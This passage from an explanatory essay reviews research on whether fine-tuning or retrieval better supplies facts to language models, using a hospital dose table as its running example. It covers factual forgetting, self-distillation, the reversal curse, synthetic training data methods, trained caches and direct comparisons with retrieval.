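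The smallest adapter in the experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a rank of 1 and 1.15 million parameters. It stored about 2.3 million bits, a little over half of what the pharmacy needs. Rank is the setting that controls an adapter's size, and an adapter of rank 16 would have 16 times as many parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold about 37 million bits, or nine times what the pharmacy needs.

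How much an adapter stores also depends on where the developer puts it. On a smaller Qwen model, adapters of about the same size stored 2.27 bits per parameter in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, but only 0.53 in the attention layers. The evidence on rank is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that higher ranks stored more bits per parameter, while *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower ranks can be more efficient. The second result may be the better guide for a dose table, because it comes from tests of new knowledge, while the first comes from random strings.

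A model with room for a fact also won't necessarily learn it in training. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training data for a task and trained the same adapter in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret information, while reinforcement learning stored none. The model almost never guessed a secret during reinforcement learning, so there was almost nothing to reward. If a hospital uses reinforcement learning to teach its model to check for interactions, the model is therefore unlikely to learn the dose table as well.

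Even with supervised fine-tuning, repeating the facts takes many tokens. Giving 100,000 facts 1,000 exposures each means 100 million statements, or about 2 billion tokens at 20 tokens per statement. At 100 exposures, the total is still 200 million tokens, whereas the adapter that Couch priced at a few dollars used 1,000 examples. A pretrained model may need fewer exposures than Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which were trained from scratch and had to learn English as well. But Tan and colleagues also relied on heavy repetition, training their 1.5-billion-parameter model on each string about 160 times.

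Each fact also has to appear in varied wording. In earlier work that Allen-Zhu and Li describe, models that saw each biography in only one wording could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it. The hospital would therefore have to write or generate many versions of every entry in its dose table, and do so again for each dose that changes.

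## What goes wrong when fine-tuning teaches new facts

Adding facts by fine-tuning is expensive because it takes so much repetition and rewording, but a hospital might decide to pay for it. The better evidence for premise 2, that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts to the weights, is that the model can lose old facts while it learns new ones. It can also learn a fact thoroughly and still fail to produce it when a pharmacist asks.

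### New facts at the expense of old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether one of Google's PaLM 2 models already knew the answers, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly before. These errors, which researchers call hallucinations, rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

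Because unknown facts take longer to learn, a developer can avoid much of the damage by stopping the training early. The developer can also leave the unknown facts out of the training data or replace their answers with "I don't know". All three remedies work by not teaching the new facts, so they suit a developer who only wants to teach a format but don't help a hospital that wants its dose table in the model's weights.

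Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on models that a hospital could run itself. They used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The questions asked for simple facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They asked the model each question 20 times, each time with different, randomly chosen worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did, and left the rest out of the main experiment.

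They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They held out another set of known facts and measured accuracy on it to see how fine-tuning affected knowledge the model already had. The facts were mostly unrelated, so learning one was unlikely to help with another.

In its first one or two passes through the data, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the question format and answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly. Then it started to learn the unknown facts, and its held-out accuracy fell to 78%. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%. The loss therefore came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Kaplan and colleagues call this loss factual forgetting. It was somewhat smaller in the two larger models, which finished at about 85% with the new facts and 95 to 97% without them.

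Accuracy fell further on facts that the models recalled less reliably. The smallest model's accuracy dropped from 64% to 43% on questions that it had sometimes answered correctly before fine-tuning, and the larger models lost 18 or 19 points. A small model's knowledge of pharmacology probably includes many such facts. On facts that the model could produce only occasionally, even training solely on facts that it already recalled cut accuracy from about 15% to 5%, so the 96% figure applies only to facts that the model recalls reliably.

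### Teaching the task without the facts

Kaplan and colleagues also trained only some of the weights in the smallest model and froze the rest. The known facts in the training data show whether a model has learned the task, which is to answer short questions in the expected format.

| Weights trained | Accuracy on known training facts | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
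| All | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| MLP layers only | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Attention layers only | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | 1.00 | none supplied | 0.96 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts, even though it was trained on them as often as the other versions were. The model also kept nearly all its old knowledge. Versions with other parts frozen had intermediate results, and versions that learned more new facts tended to forget more old ones.

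This result supports the advice to train habits and supply facts, since it suggests that fine-tuning can change a model's habits without much affecting its stored facts. But answering "Which country is X in?" with a country name is a format rather than a reasoning habit, so the experiment mainly supports the weaker claim that fine-tuning is good for form. In the larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one group of weights within the attention layers.

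### Why similar names interfere

Why should learning where one town is make a model forget where another is? Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations:

- **Behaviour.** Every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model gets into the way of answering whether or not it knows. If so, any unknown facts should do about the same harm.
- **Capacity.** New facts push out old ones as the weights fill up. If so, the harm should depend on how many facts there are, whatever they are about.
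- **Interference.** The model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing its answer for one name also shifts its answers for others like it. If so, the harm should depend on how much the new names resemble the old ones.

To decide between them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, but by only about 4 points when the names were random identifiers.

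Neither behaviour nor capacity explains that difference. The researchers found further evidence for interference by replacing one or two pieces of the place names with random tokens. With 10,000 invented facts, the model lost 10.3 points for the fully name-like places, 7.2 and 3.8 for the partly scrambled ones, and 2.1 for the random identifiers. The loss was larger when the model's internal representations of the names had more closely resembled those of real cities before fine-tuning. A developer could therefore measure this similarity in advance to get some idea of which new facts are risky.

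Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's factual memory as one large table of numbers that all the facts share. Each place has a vector *k*, and each possible answer has a vector *u*. When a training step teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for country *y* as the location of Milan changes by approximately

Δ*s*(Milan, *y*) = *η* × ⟨*u*(*y*), *u*(Greece) − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*(Bergadena), *k*(Milan)⟩

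Here *η* is the size of the training step, *ū* is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The middle term is the push towards Greece. The last term is the share of that push that reaches Milan, which is large for Bergadena and smaller for a random identifier.

Over many new facts, these pushes add up to noise in the scores the model gives each country for Milan. The variance of this noise grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when the noise exceeds Italy's lead over the next most likely country. Facts the model knew less securely start with a smaller lead, which is consistent with the model forgetting more of them.

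The formula is only a rough guide. The random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, and the name-like places 0.71. With those figures, a million random identifiers should do more harm than 10,000 name-like places, but in the experiment they did less than half as much. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative.

Capacity may also matter. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining text back into the training data greatly reduces forgetting, but a model's limited capacity sets a minimum level of forgetting.

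If a hospital fine-tunes a model on a new dose table, the facts most at risk from interference may be those about related drugs, because their names often share parts on purpose, as lisinopril, enalapril and ramipril do. Kaplan and colleagues tested place names, not drug names, so the hospital would need to check this for itself.

### Learning the facts without the forgetting

The researchers also found a way to teach the new facts and keep most of the old ones, which they call self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy. Then they train it on the known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving its predictions away from those of the frozen copy:

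loss = ordinary training loss + *λ* × (difference between the model's probabilities and the copy's)

*λ* controls the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the model forgets more, and if it is too strong, the model takes much longer to learn the new facts. At the chosen *λ*, the smallest model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary fine-tuning. It finished with 91% of the held-out questions correct instead of 78%, a drop of 2 points from its peak instead of about 15. The two larger models finished with about 95% of the held-out questions correct.

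A copy that doesn't know the new facts can still help a model learn them, because it supplies probabilities for the alternatives. Penalising changes to only the 76 tokens that the copy rated most likely at each point worked nearly as well as using all of them, while penalising changes to 76 random tokens made no difference. The model can raise the probability of a new answer without also reordering all the alternatives.

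Methods that limit changes to the weights worked much less well than methods that limit changes to the predictions. With a LoRA adapter, the model finished at only 81 to 83% on the held-out questions. Keeping the new facts in separate weights does not prevent interference, because the adapter's output feeds into the same calculation as everything else.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers were trained. These differences are less certain because the test had only 229 questions. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy ended only 2.6 points below where it had started, so a developer who isn't trying to teach facts may not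 have much of a problem.

Self-distillation considerably weakens premise 2. By running a second copy of the model during training, a developer can now avoid most of the loss of other facts, which may be the main objection to putting facts in the weights. The method is new and has been tested only on short questions and far fewer facts than the 100,000 in the hospital's table. It is also aimed at the forgetting of facts, whereas *InstructReplay* (2026) addresses the separate harm that factual fine-tuning does to a model's general behaviour. Still, anyone who repeats the 2023 slogan that fine-tuning is not for facts should explain what is wrong with this method.

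### When a whole category is new

The model had already learned half the training facts in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment. A hospital's own dosing rules might all be new to the model, and training on only new facts seems to be worse.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining and left out the other 1,000. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the four categories. In some versions, every question in one category, such as university, was about people left out of the pretraining.

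Accuracy on known facts fell by more than half in that category, and by less in the other categories and on real facts from Wikipedia. The proportion of new facts mattered less than whether the category still contained any known ones. Accuracy fell gradually until new facts made up most of the category if the researchers kept the known facts in, but even a small number of new facts reduced it severely once the known ones were removed.

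This is hard to explain by interference alone. Dang and colleagues normally trained for three passes through the data, but they say a model learns most of the new facts when trained for 20. Much of the harm must therefore have come before the model had learned them. Training on questions it can't answer may teach a model to guess, a behavioural explanation that Kaplan and colleagues' results with random identifiers seemed to rule out. The two findings are compatible if the known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' training data kept the model from learning to guess.

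Dang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that as accuracy fell, the model gave less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. When they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to what it had been, much of the damage disappeared, both in the affected category and on Wikipedia facts. But on the Wikipedia questions, attention to the names fell further even as accuracy recovered, so weaker attention to names can't be the full cause.

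The harm spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. After training on unknown facts in one reasoning task, the model lost 16.6 points on tasks that used similar words to ask for something different, and 6.7 on tasks that asked for the same thing in different words. Hospital staff who ask about doses in the standard phrasing of the training data would therefore be the most affected.

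As a simple remedy, the researchers trained a model on unknown facts first and saved a batch of known ones, a fifth of the data, for the end. The model was nearly as accurate on old facts as one trained entirely on known facts, and more accurate than when they shuffled the same examples together. Even 5% of known facts at the end helped. A hospital could finish training with doses the model already knew, then check that the model still knew the new table.

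### Forgotten or only hidden

A fine-tuned model can answer a question wrongly while its weights still hold the fact. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a small model on two groups of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the groups. Recall of the other group collapsed almost immediately. As training continued on the new facts alone, recall partly recovered, then began to decline slowly. Since the fine-tuning data never included the old facts, the model must have kept them throughout the collapse.

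Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. When the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, the early training steps push every stored fact towards that region. This hides old facts whose answers lie elsewhere, but leaves the differences between them intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push interferes with them too, and further training reverses it. The slow decline afterwards is real loss, caused by small changes specific to each fact. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update was enough to restore old facts.

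Kaplan and colleagues spread their invented places evenly over many countries, so their experiment on names probably produced little of this shared push. A dose table might produce more, because nearly every answer is a number of milligrams. If so, a hospital that tests its model early in training may find other facts missing and stop training too soon. Stopping early helps a developer who doesn't want the new facts, but it could leave the hospital with the model at its worst.

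### Facts that work in only one direction

Some failures affect the new facts themselves, which a model may be able to recall in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked a question like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", but was right only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts that put the name first in training, it could describe the person in half of cases but never supply the name from the description, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

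Berglund and colleagues tried several model sizes, more data, and extra examples of other facts written in both orders, and none of it helped. They also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This result is weaker evidence because they didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal personal information.

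Models don't have this trouble with facts in their context. Given "A is B" in the prompt, GPT-4 readily infers that B is A. A pharmacy model with the dose table in its context could find both a drug's maximum dose and the drugs with a given maximum, while a model trained on the table might manage only the first. This is one of the best reasons to supply facts in the context, and it holds whether or not fine-tuning makes the model forget other facts.

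Three years later, researchers have reduced the problem but not removed it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still scored close to zero on reversed questions after standard fine-tuning. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early remedy, which was to train on each text a second time with the word order reversed and the names left intact. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a newer remedy, which trains the model to write out a full sentence after seeing it with some words hidden. This raised Gemma's score to 45% on facts about invented celebrities and 17% on comparisons between nonsense words.

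Hiding words worked only if the hidden words sometimes included the one that the reversed question asks for. Otherwise the score went back to zero. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as different as those of two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model had stored them as two separate entries rather than as one fact.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a stranger method in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, although these contain no information about whom Alice married. A 1-billion-parameter model then answered up to half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. That is still far too few for a pharmacy, so the hospital's surest option is to write every fact in both directions,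 which doubles the number of statements it needs.

### Facts that answer only some requests

A model can fail to retrieve a fact it has learned even when the question runs in the same direction as the training statement. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on invented countries and their capitals. In the first stage, one copy was trained only on statements of the facts, such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same statements and on four other forms of each fact, including a question and a short entry, "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements.

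Both copies could complete the new statements more than 99% of the time. The researchers then gave them the beginning of a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a format that neither had seen in training. The copy that had learned only from statements never produced the right capital, while the other did so 97.7% of the time. The second stage was the same for both, so the difference came entirely from their earlier training. The first copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the statements.

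The model's skill at answering in different forms depended little on the particular facts used to teach it. A copy trained first on the wrong capital for every country still answered 64% of the list entries correctly after learning the new facts, and one that had practised on currencies reached 90%. The failures also depended on the last few words of the request. When the researchers rewrote the list entry to end in "is", like the training statements, the statement-only model's accuracy rose from almost zero to more than 80%.

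They traced much of the effect to the model's internal state just before it answers. When they replaced the state produced by the list entry with one from an ordinary statement, accuracy rose from zero to 96%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well. So the model trained only on statements had learned the capitals, but the list entry did not put it in a state to retrieve them.

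This agrees with Vasudeva and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can teach a model to retrieve facts it already stores, and it supports the idea that facts are separable from ways of using them. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model with only one form of question may therefore wrongly conclude that the model failed to learn certain facts, or that it will be able to use them on the ward.

The problem is probably smaller in the models that hospitals would use. Before any correction to its internal state, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters already answered 60% of the list entries. A model already trained to follow instructions will have seen many more kinds of request. Fixing the problem may also take little extra data. Jang and colleagues found that rewording 5% of the new facts as other statements barely helped with the list entries, but presenting 5% in the other request forms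 raised accuracy on the remaining facts from zero to 38%. For requests ending in "The capital of X:", the same change raised accuracy from 2% to 72%.

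## Better ways to write facts into the weights

Jang and colleagues' results suggest that some of these failures come from the training text, which a developer can change, rather than from fine-tuning itself. The best case against premise 2 is that fine-tuning looks bad at teaching facts mainly because people have trained models on the wrong material.

Jack Morris (2025) made this case to software engineers in *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is*. Morris is the first author of the study that estimated a model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because he has started a company to build models that people can teach.

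### The trouble with context and retrieval

Morris's first objection is that long contexts slow the model down. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one high-end graphics card can write up to 10,000 tokens a second when each user supplies 1,000 tokens of context, but only 130 when each supplies 128,000. A hospital that pasted its whole handbook into every question would need far more hardware to serve the same number of pharmacists.

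Retrieval avoids most of this cost, but it can return the wrong passages. Morris found that in a collection split equally between Visa and Mastercard documents, the embeddings of the two brands were mixed together, because a general-purpose embedding mostly captures that the documents are about credit cards. Leaflets for two similar drugs could be mixed up in the same way. Morris has built embeddings that take the surrounding documents into account, which helps. But he thinks no embedding can solve the problem for questions whose answers are spread across a whole collection, because any handful of retrieved passages will leave something out.

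Morris admits that when he tried to write a benchmark of such questions, he struggled to think of examples that retrieval couldn't handle in practice. This weakens his argument quite a lot, at least for a pharmacy, where most questions are about one or two drugs.

Morris's alternative is to train the documents into the weights, but the obvious way fails. His team trained a model on an annual financial report from the manufacturer 3M until it could reproduce the text perfectly. When they asked it for a poem about 3M's 2025 fiscal year, it answered, "The passage of a passage is a poem," and stopped. Morris blames the size of the change to the model and the training text, which looked nothing like users' requests.

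### Turning a small corpus into a large one

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model needs to see a fact in varied wording before it can answer questions about it. When the fact appears in hundreds of different sentences, memorising each one becomes harder than learning what they have in common. Popular subjects are already written about in many ways. Linear algebra, for example, appears in textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and computer code, whereas a hospital's handbook may state each rule only once.

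Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, supplied the missing variety with a method called EntiGraph. It has three steps:

1. A large model reads a document and lists its important people, places and concepts. For a page on blood thinners, the list might include warfarin, aspirin, bleeding and kidney disease.
2. For every pair and every group of three on the list, the large model writes a passage about how they are related in that document. It has the document in its context, which makes it less likely to invent things.
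3. The small model trains on all these passages, mixed with some ordinary pretraining text to limit forgetting.

They tried this on 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 to expand these into 455 million tokens, about 350 for each original token, and trained Llama 3 8B on the result for two epochs. They then tested the model on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions.

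| Llama 3 8B | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After EntiGraph | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse. Simple paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose much more slowly with more paraphrases than with more EntiGraph text. EntiGraph achieved 80% of the improvement that retrieval did, and the model trained on its text beat GPT-4's closed-book score of 51.3%.

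Retrieval with Llama was a fairly weak baseline, though. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors came from Llama using the article poorly. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the article in its context. A small model that used the article better would widen the gap between retrieval and training.

It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain it by treating a corpus as a network of links between entities. If one sentence connects A to B and another connects B to C, a model that only memorises will miss the connection between A and C. A generated passage about A and C states it outright. In their simplified model, accuracy after *t* generated passages is roughly

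accuracy = *p* + *C* × (1 − Σₖ *μ*(*k*) × (1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

Here *p* is the share of links that the corpus states directly, and *C* is the share that a reader could work out by following a chain of stated links. Some of those are easier to reach than others. For links of type *k*, *μ*(*k*) is how common they are and *a*ₖ is the chance that the next passage supplies one. The easy links come first, so accuracy climbs quickly, then slowly, and finally levels off because rewriting can't supply a fact that the corpus doesn't imply. This curve fits the measured scores closely.

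### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose what to write. The model reads a document, proposes ways to study it, such as drawing up a timeline or inventing an analogy, and carries out each one. In the version shown here, they also told the model what kind of test it would be given. For each training method, they generated about 4 billion words and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them.

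| Llama 3.1 8B | Obscure facts from Wikipedia | Questions on company filings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7% | 6% |
| Trained on the documents, repeated | 16% | 10% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 26% | 18% |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 48% | 17% |
| Trained with Active Reading | 66% | 25% |
| Untrained, with the right document in context | 66% | 44% |

The trained model answered the Wikipedia questions as well from memory as the untrained model did with the document in its context, which contradicts the slogan that fine-tuning is not for facts. Active Reading seems to work because the text it produces is varied. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts, but they were much more alike.

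Some of the gain may come from better recall rather than new knowledge, because Llama had almost certainly seen these Wikipedia articles in pretraining. The untrained 8B model is also weak at answering from a document. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to follow instructions scored 91% with the document in context. On the company filings, which often require calculation as well as recall, the trained model fell far short of even the untrained one with the document in context. Lin and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap remains between closed-book answers and good retrieval.

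Expanding the training set to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, still under 2% of the encyclopedia, sharply reduced accuracy on the original questions. A much higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text fixed this, but training took a lot of compute. The model trained on all of Wikipedia processed 8 trillion tokens. Its accuracy on the full set of obscure questions rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, which matched models dozens of times its size but was still far below 66%.

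The 8B model learned more from text it had written itself than from text written by the 70B model, scoring 66% against 62%. A hospital that can't send its documents elsewhere could therefore generate the training text on its own machines.

### Adding knowledge without spoiling the assistant

Developers often release an open model in two versions: a base model straight from pretraining, and an instruct model with further training in following requests. Training the instruct model on raw documents tends to damage that further training, as the 3M poem illustrates. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, avoid the damage with a method called Decoupled Knowledge Learning. They train an adapter on the base model and then add it to the instruct model:

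new weights = instruct model's weights + *α* × change learned by the base model

They choose *α*, a number between 0 and 1, by testing a few values. During training they also give the base model the instruct model's token embeddings, so that the adapter will work when they move it to the instruct model. The training text is the documents plus some generated questions and answers, which are about half as long as the documents. This is far less text than EntiGraph uses.

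| Model and documents | Closed-book, before → after | With retrieval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first IBM manual | 53.7% → 73.8% | 71.8% → 86.6% |
| Mistral 7B, second IBM manual | 27.5% → 41.0% | 61.2% → 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B, ten general articles | 17.6% → 25.8% | 50.4% → 54.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, first IBM manual | 18.4% → 25.4% | 40.7% → 48.9% |

The gain was largest on questions for which the retrieved passages lacked the answer. On such questions about the first manual, Mistral's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 79.3%. The method did not change Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five general benchmarks.

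The first manual makes the method look better than it probably is. Mistral could already answer more than half of the questions without it. Judging by the overall scores, the search also failed on about two questions in five, which is poor for a manual of only 15,000 words. A manual that short fits in most current context windows, but Bhushan and colleagues did not compare their method with pasting in the full text. On the ten articles, the trained model still got three quarters of the questions wrong when it answered from memory. The results are much better evidence for combining training with retrieval than for replacing retrieval.

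It takes less work to keep the documents as they are and put a study instruction in front of each one. *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2025) used ten such instructions, for example to concentrate on core principles or to look for hidden assumptions. The model trains only on predicting the document, with the instruction in its context. After training on medical journals and textbooks this way, Llama 2 7B averaged 47.8% on medical exams, compared with 46.0% after ordinary training on the same texts and 45.1% before training. On financial tasks, the corresponding scores were 68.0, 63.6 and 61.5.

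These gains are small, and the financial tasks mostly involve classifying headlines and sentences, so the results provide little evidence about learning facts. Instructions that falsely warned the model the text was wrong still worked better than no instructions in the financial tests, so the advice explains only part of the improvement.

### A trained cache for each document

Some methods fall between putting facts in the weights and putting them in the context. As a model reads, it builds up a KV cache, the internal working data that Patel compared with the weights. This cache is why long contexts take so much memory. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a much smaller cache for a document in advance and load it in place of the text.

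To make the small cache, the model first generates questions and answers about the document one section at a time, with that section in its context. Training then adjusts the numbers in the cache until the model gives nearly the same probabilities with the cache as it did with the text. The model's weights stay frozen. Training the cache only to predict the document fails in the same way as the 3M experiment: the model can recite the text but can't answer varied questions about it.

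Across several tests on long documents, the trained caches performed as well as the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory, and the same hardware could generate 26.4 times as many tokens a second. In one test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters translated from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a 484,000-token textbook nearly four times as long as the model's context window. With a cache trained on the whole book, the model translated much better than it did with the first 130,000 tokens in context, and about as well as it did with a hand-picked selection.

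A hospital with thousands of documents would want a separate cache for each. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that users could load several separately trained caches together, but *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) found that doing so sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers trained caches for 20 fictional patient records and asked multiple-choice questions about them. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.6% with only the right cache loaded and 26.0% with all 20 loaded, below the 37.5% it scored with no records. When the researchers trained the caches together, so that the model learned to ignore the irrelevant ones, it scored 77.8% with all 20 loaded. Given the full text of the right record instead, it scored 87.4%.

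How far a document can shrink depends on what is in it. For stories, caches a hundredth of the text's length lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. For financial reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 66.8% with the text to 45.0% with a cache a twentieth of the length, and to 23.0% with one a hundredth of the length. A dose table is much more like a financial report than a story, so it would probably compress poorly too.

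The other option is a small adapter for each document, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* also evaluates. Morris points out that one copy of the main model can serve many adapters. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that caches worked better than adapters on questions about the document and on unrelated ones. Morris, however, has heard the opposite from researchers at Meta and considers the choice unsettled.

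### Paying for a fact and taking it back

These methods differ enormously in cost, and in how easily a hospital can change its mind about a fact.

| Method | Work in the published experiments | To correct or remove a fact |
|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | About 1.7 million generated tokens per text | Rewrite the affected passages and train again |
| Decoupled Knowledge Learning | 7 minutes of training for a 15,000-word manual, 34 for ten articles | Train a new adapter |
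| One cache per document | 80 passes through the self-quiz data | Retrain or delete that document's cache |
| Text in the context | None in advance, but the model reads the text every time | Edit the text |

Rewriting a fact in many ways makes it easier for the model to recall but, for the same reason, harder to correct. If a page mentions 20 entities, EntiGraph generates 1,330 passages about it, and each entity appears in 190 of them. If one of those entities is a drug and its maximum dose changes, any of its 190 passages may contain the old figure. The safest course is to regenerate those passages and retrain from the original model.

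A member of Morris's audience raised this problem by asking whether a company that reverses a one-line policy should retrain from the beginning or adjust its existing model. Morris had no established method, but he suggested that a good process for generating training data might leave out obsolete documents. Retrieval can also return an outdated rule, as he noted, but deleting an old page from a document store takes seconds.

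Caches are better in this respect. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded a random selection of caches that left out the relevant patient, accuracy on questions about that patient fell to between 27% and 31%. Deleting a cache seems to remove the information, which matters to a hospital with a legal duty to erase a record. Replacing a cache may be harder, because the new one probably has to be trained alongside some of the others.

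### When training is worth the trouble

Training takes a lot of computation once, while supplying facts in the context takes a little for every question, so which takes less overall depends on the number of questions. Morris gives no break-even point, but the EntiGraph experiment provides enough figures for a rough estimate. Llama trained on 910 million tokens, counting both passes. If each question needs one article of 5,000 tokens, the model would have to answer 182,000 questions to read that many tokens in its context. If each question needs the whole corpus of 1.3 million tokens, it would have to answer only 700. The real break-even points are higher, because this estimate leaves out the computation needed to generate the training text, and training on a token takes more computation than reading one.

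Training therefore saves the most on questions about a whole corpus, which are also where retrieval is weakest, but researchers have tested these questions least. Yang and colleagues show their model comparing one writer's articles on dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*, though no generated passage had combined the two. They call the example artificial. The Kalamang textbook is better evidence, since translating a sentence can draw on grammar and vocabulary from anywhere in the book.

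The hospital's dose table is close to the worst candidate for any of these methods, because it changes often, consists of numbers, and most questions about it concern a single row. A much better candidate is a long clinical handbook that the hospital revises once a year and that staff consult thousands of times a week on questions that span several chapters. Even with the handbook, the hospital should probably keep its search system, because both EntiGraph and Decoupled Knowledge Learning worked best in combination with retrieval. Morris also expects to use both training and retrieval, perhaps with a big training run every day and retrieval for every question. When a listener doubted that weights were the best place for information, Morris replied, "I'm not saying that it's best to store information in weights." He claimed that training can achieve a lot and that hardly anyone was using it.

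## Looking facts up compared with memorising them

Premise 3 is that a model answers better from facts in its context than from the same facts in its weights. To test this, researchers train one model on a set of documents, give another model passages retrieved from the same documents, and ask both the same questions. Retrieval has given better answers in most of these comparisons since 2023. How much better depends on how thoroughly the researchers trained the first model and how easily a search could find the answers.

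### The first direct comparisons

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared the two methods using Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the training data of their three 7-billion-parameter models ended. GPT-4 wrote four-choice questions about the articles, and 910 passed a manual check. They trained one copy of each model on the articles by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, and another on the articles plus ten paraphrases of each passage. For retrieval, they left the weights unchanged and used an embedding search to put relevant passages in the context.

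| Model | No help | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

After training on the articles alone, Llama 2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose with every paraphrase the researchers added, but even with ten paraphrases the models were 19 to 31 points behind retrieval. Retrieval also worked better with the original weights than with the trained ones.

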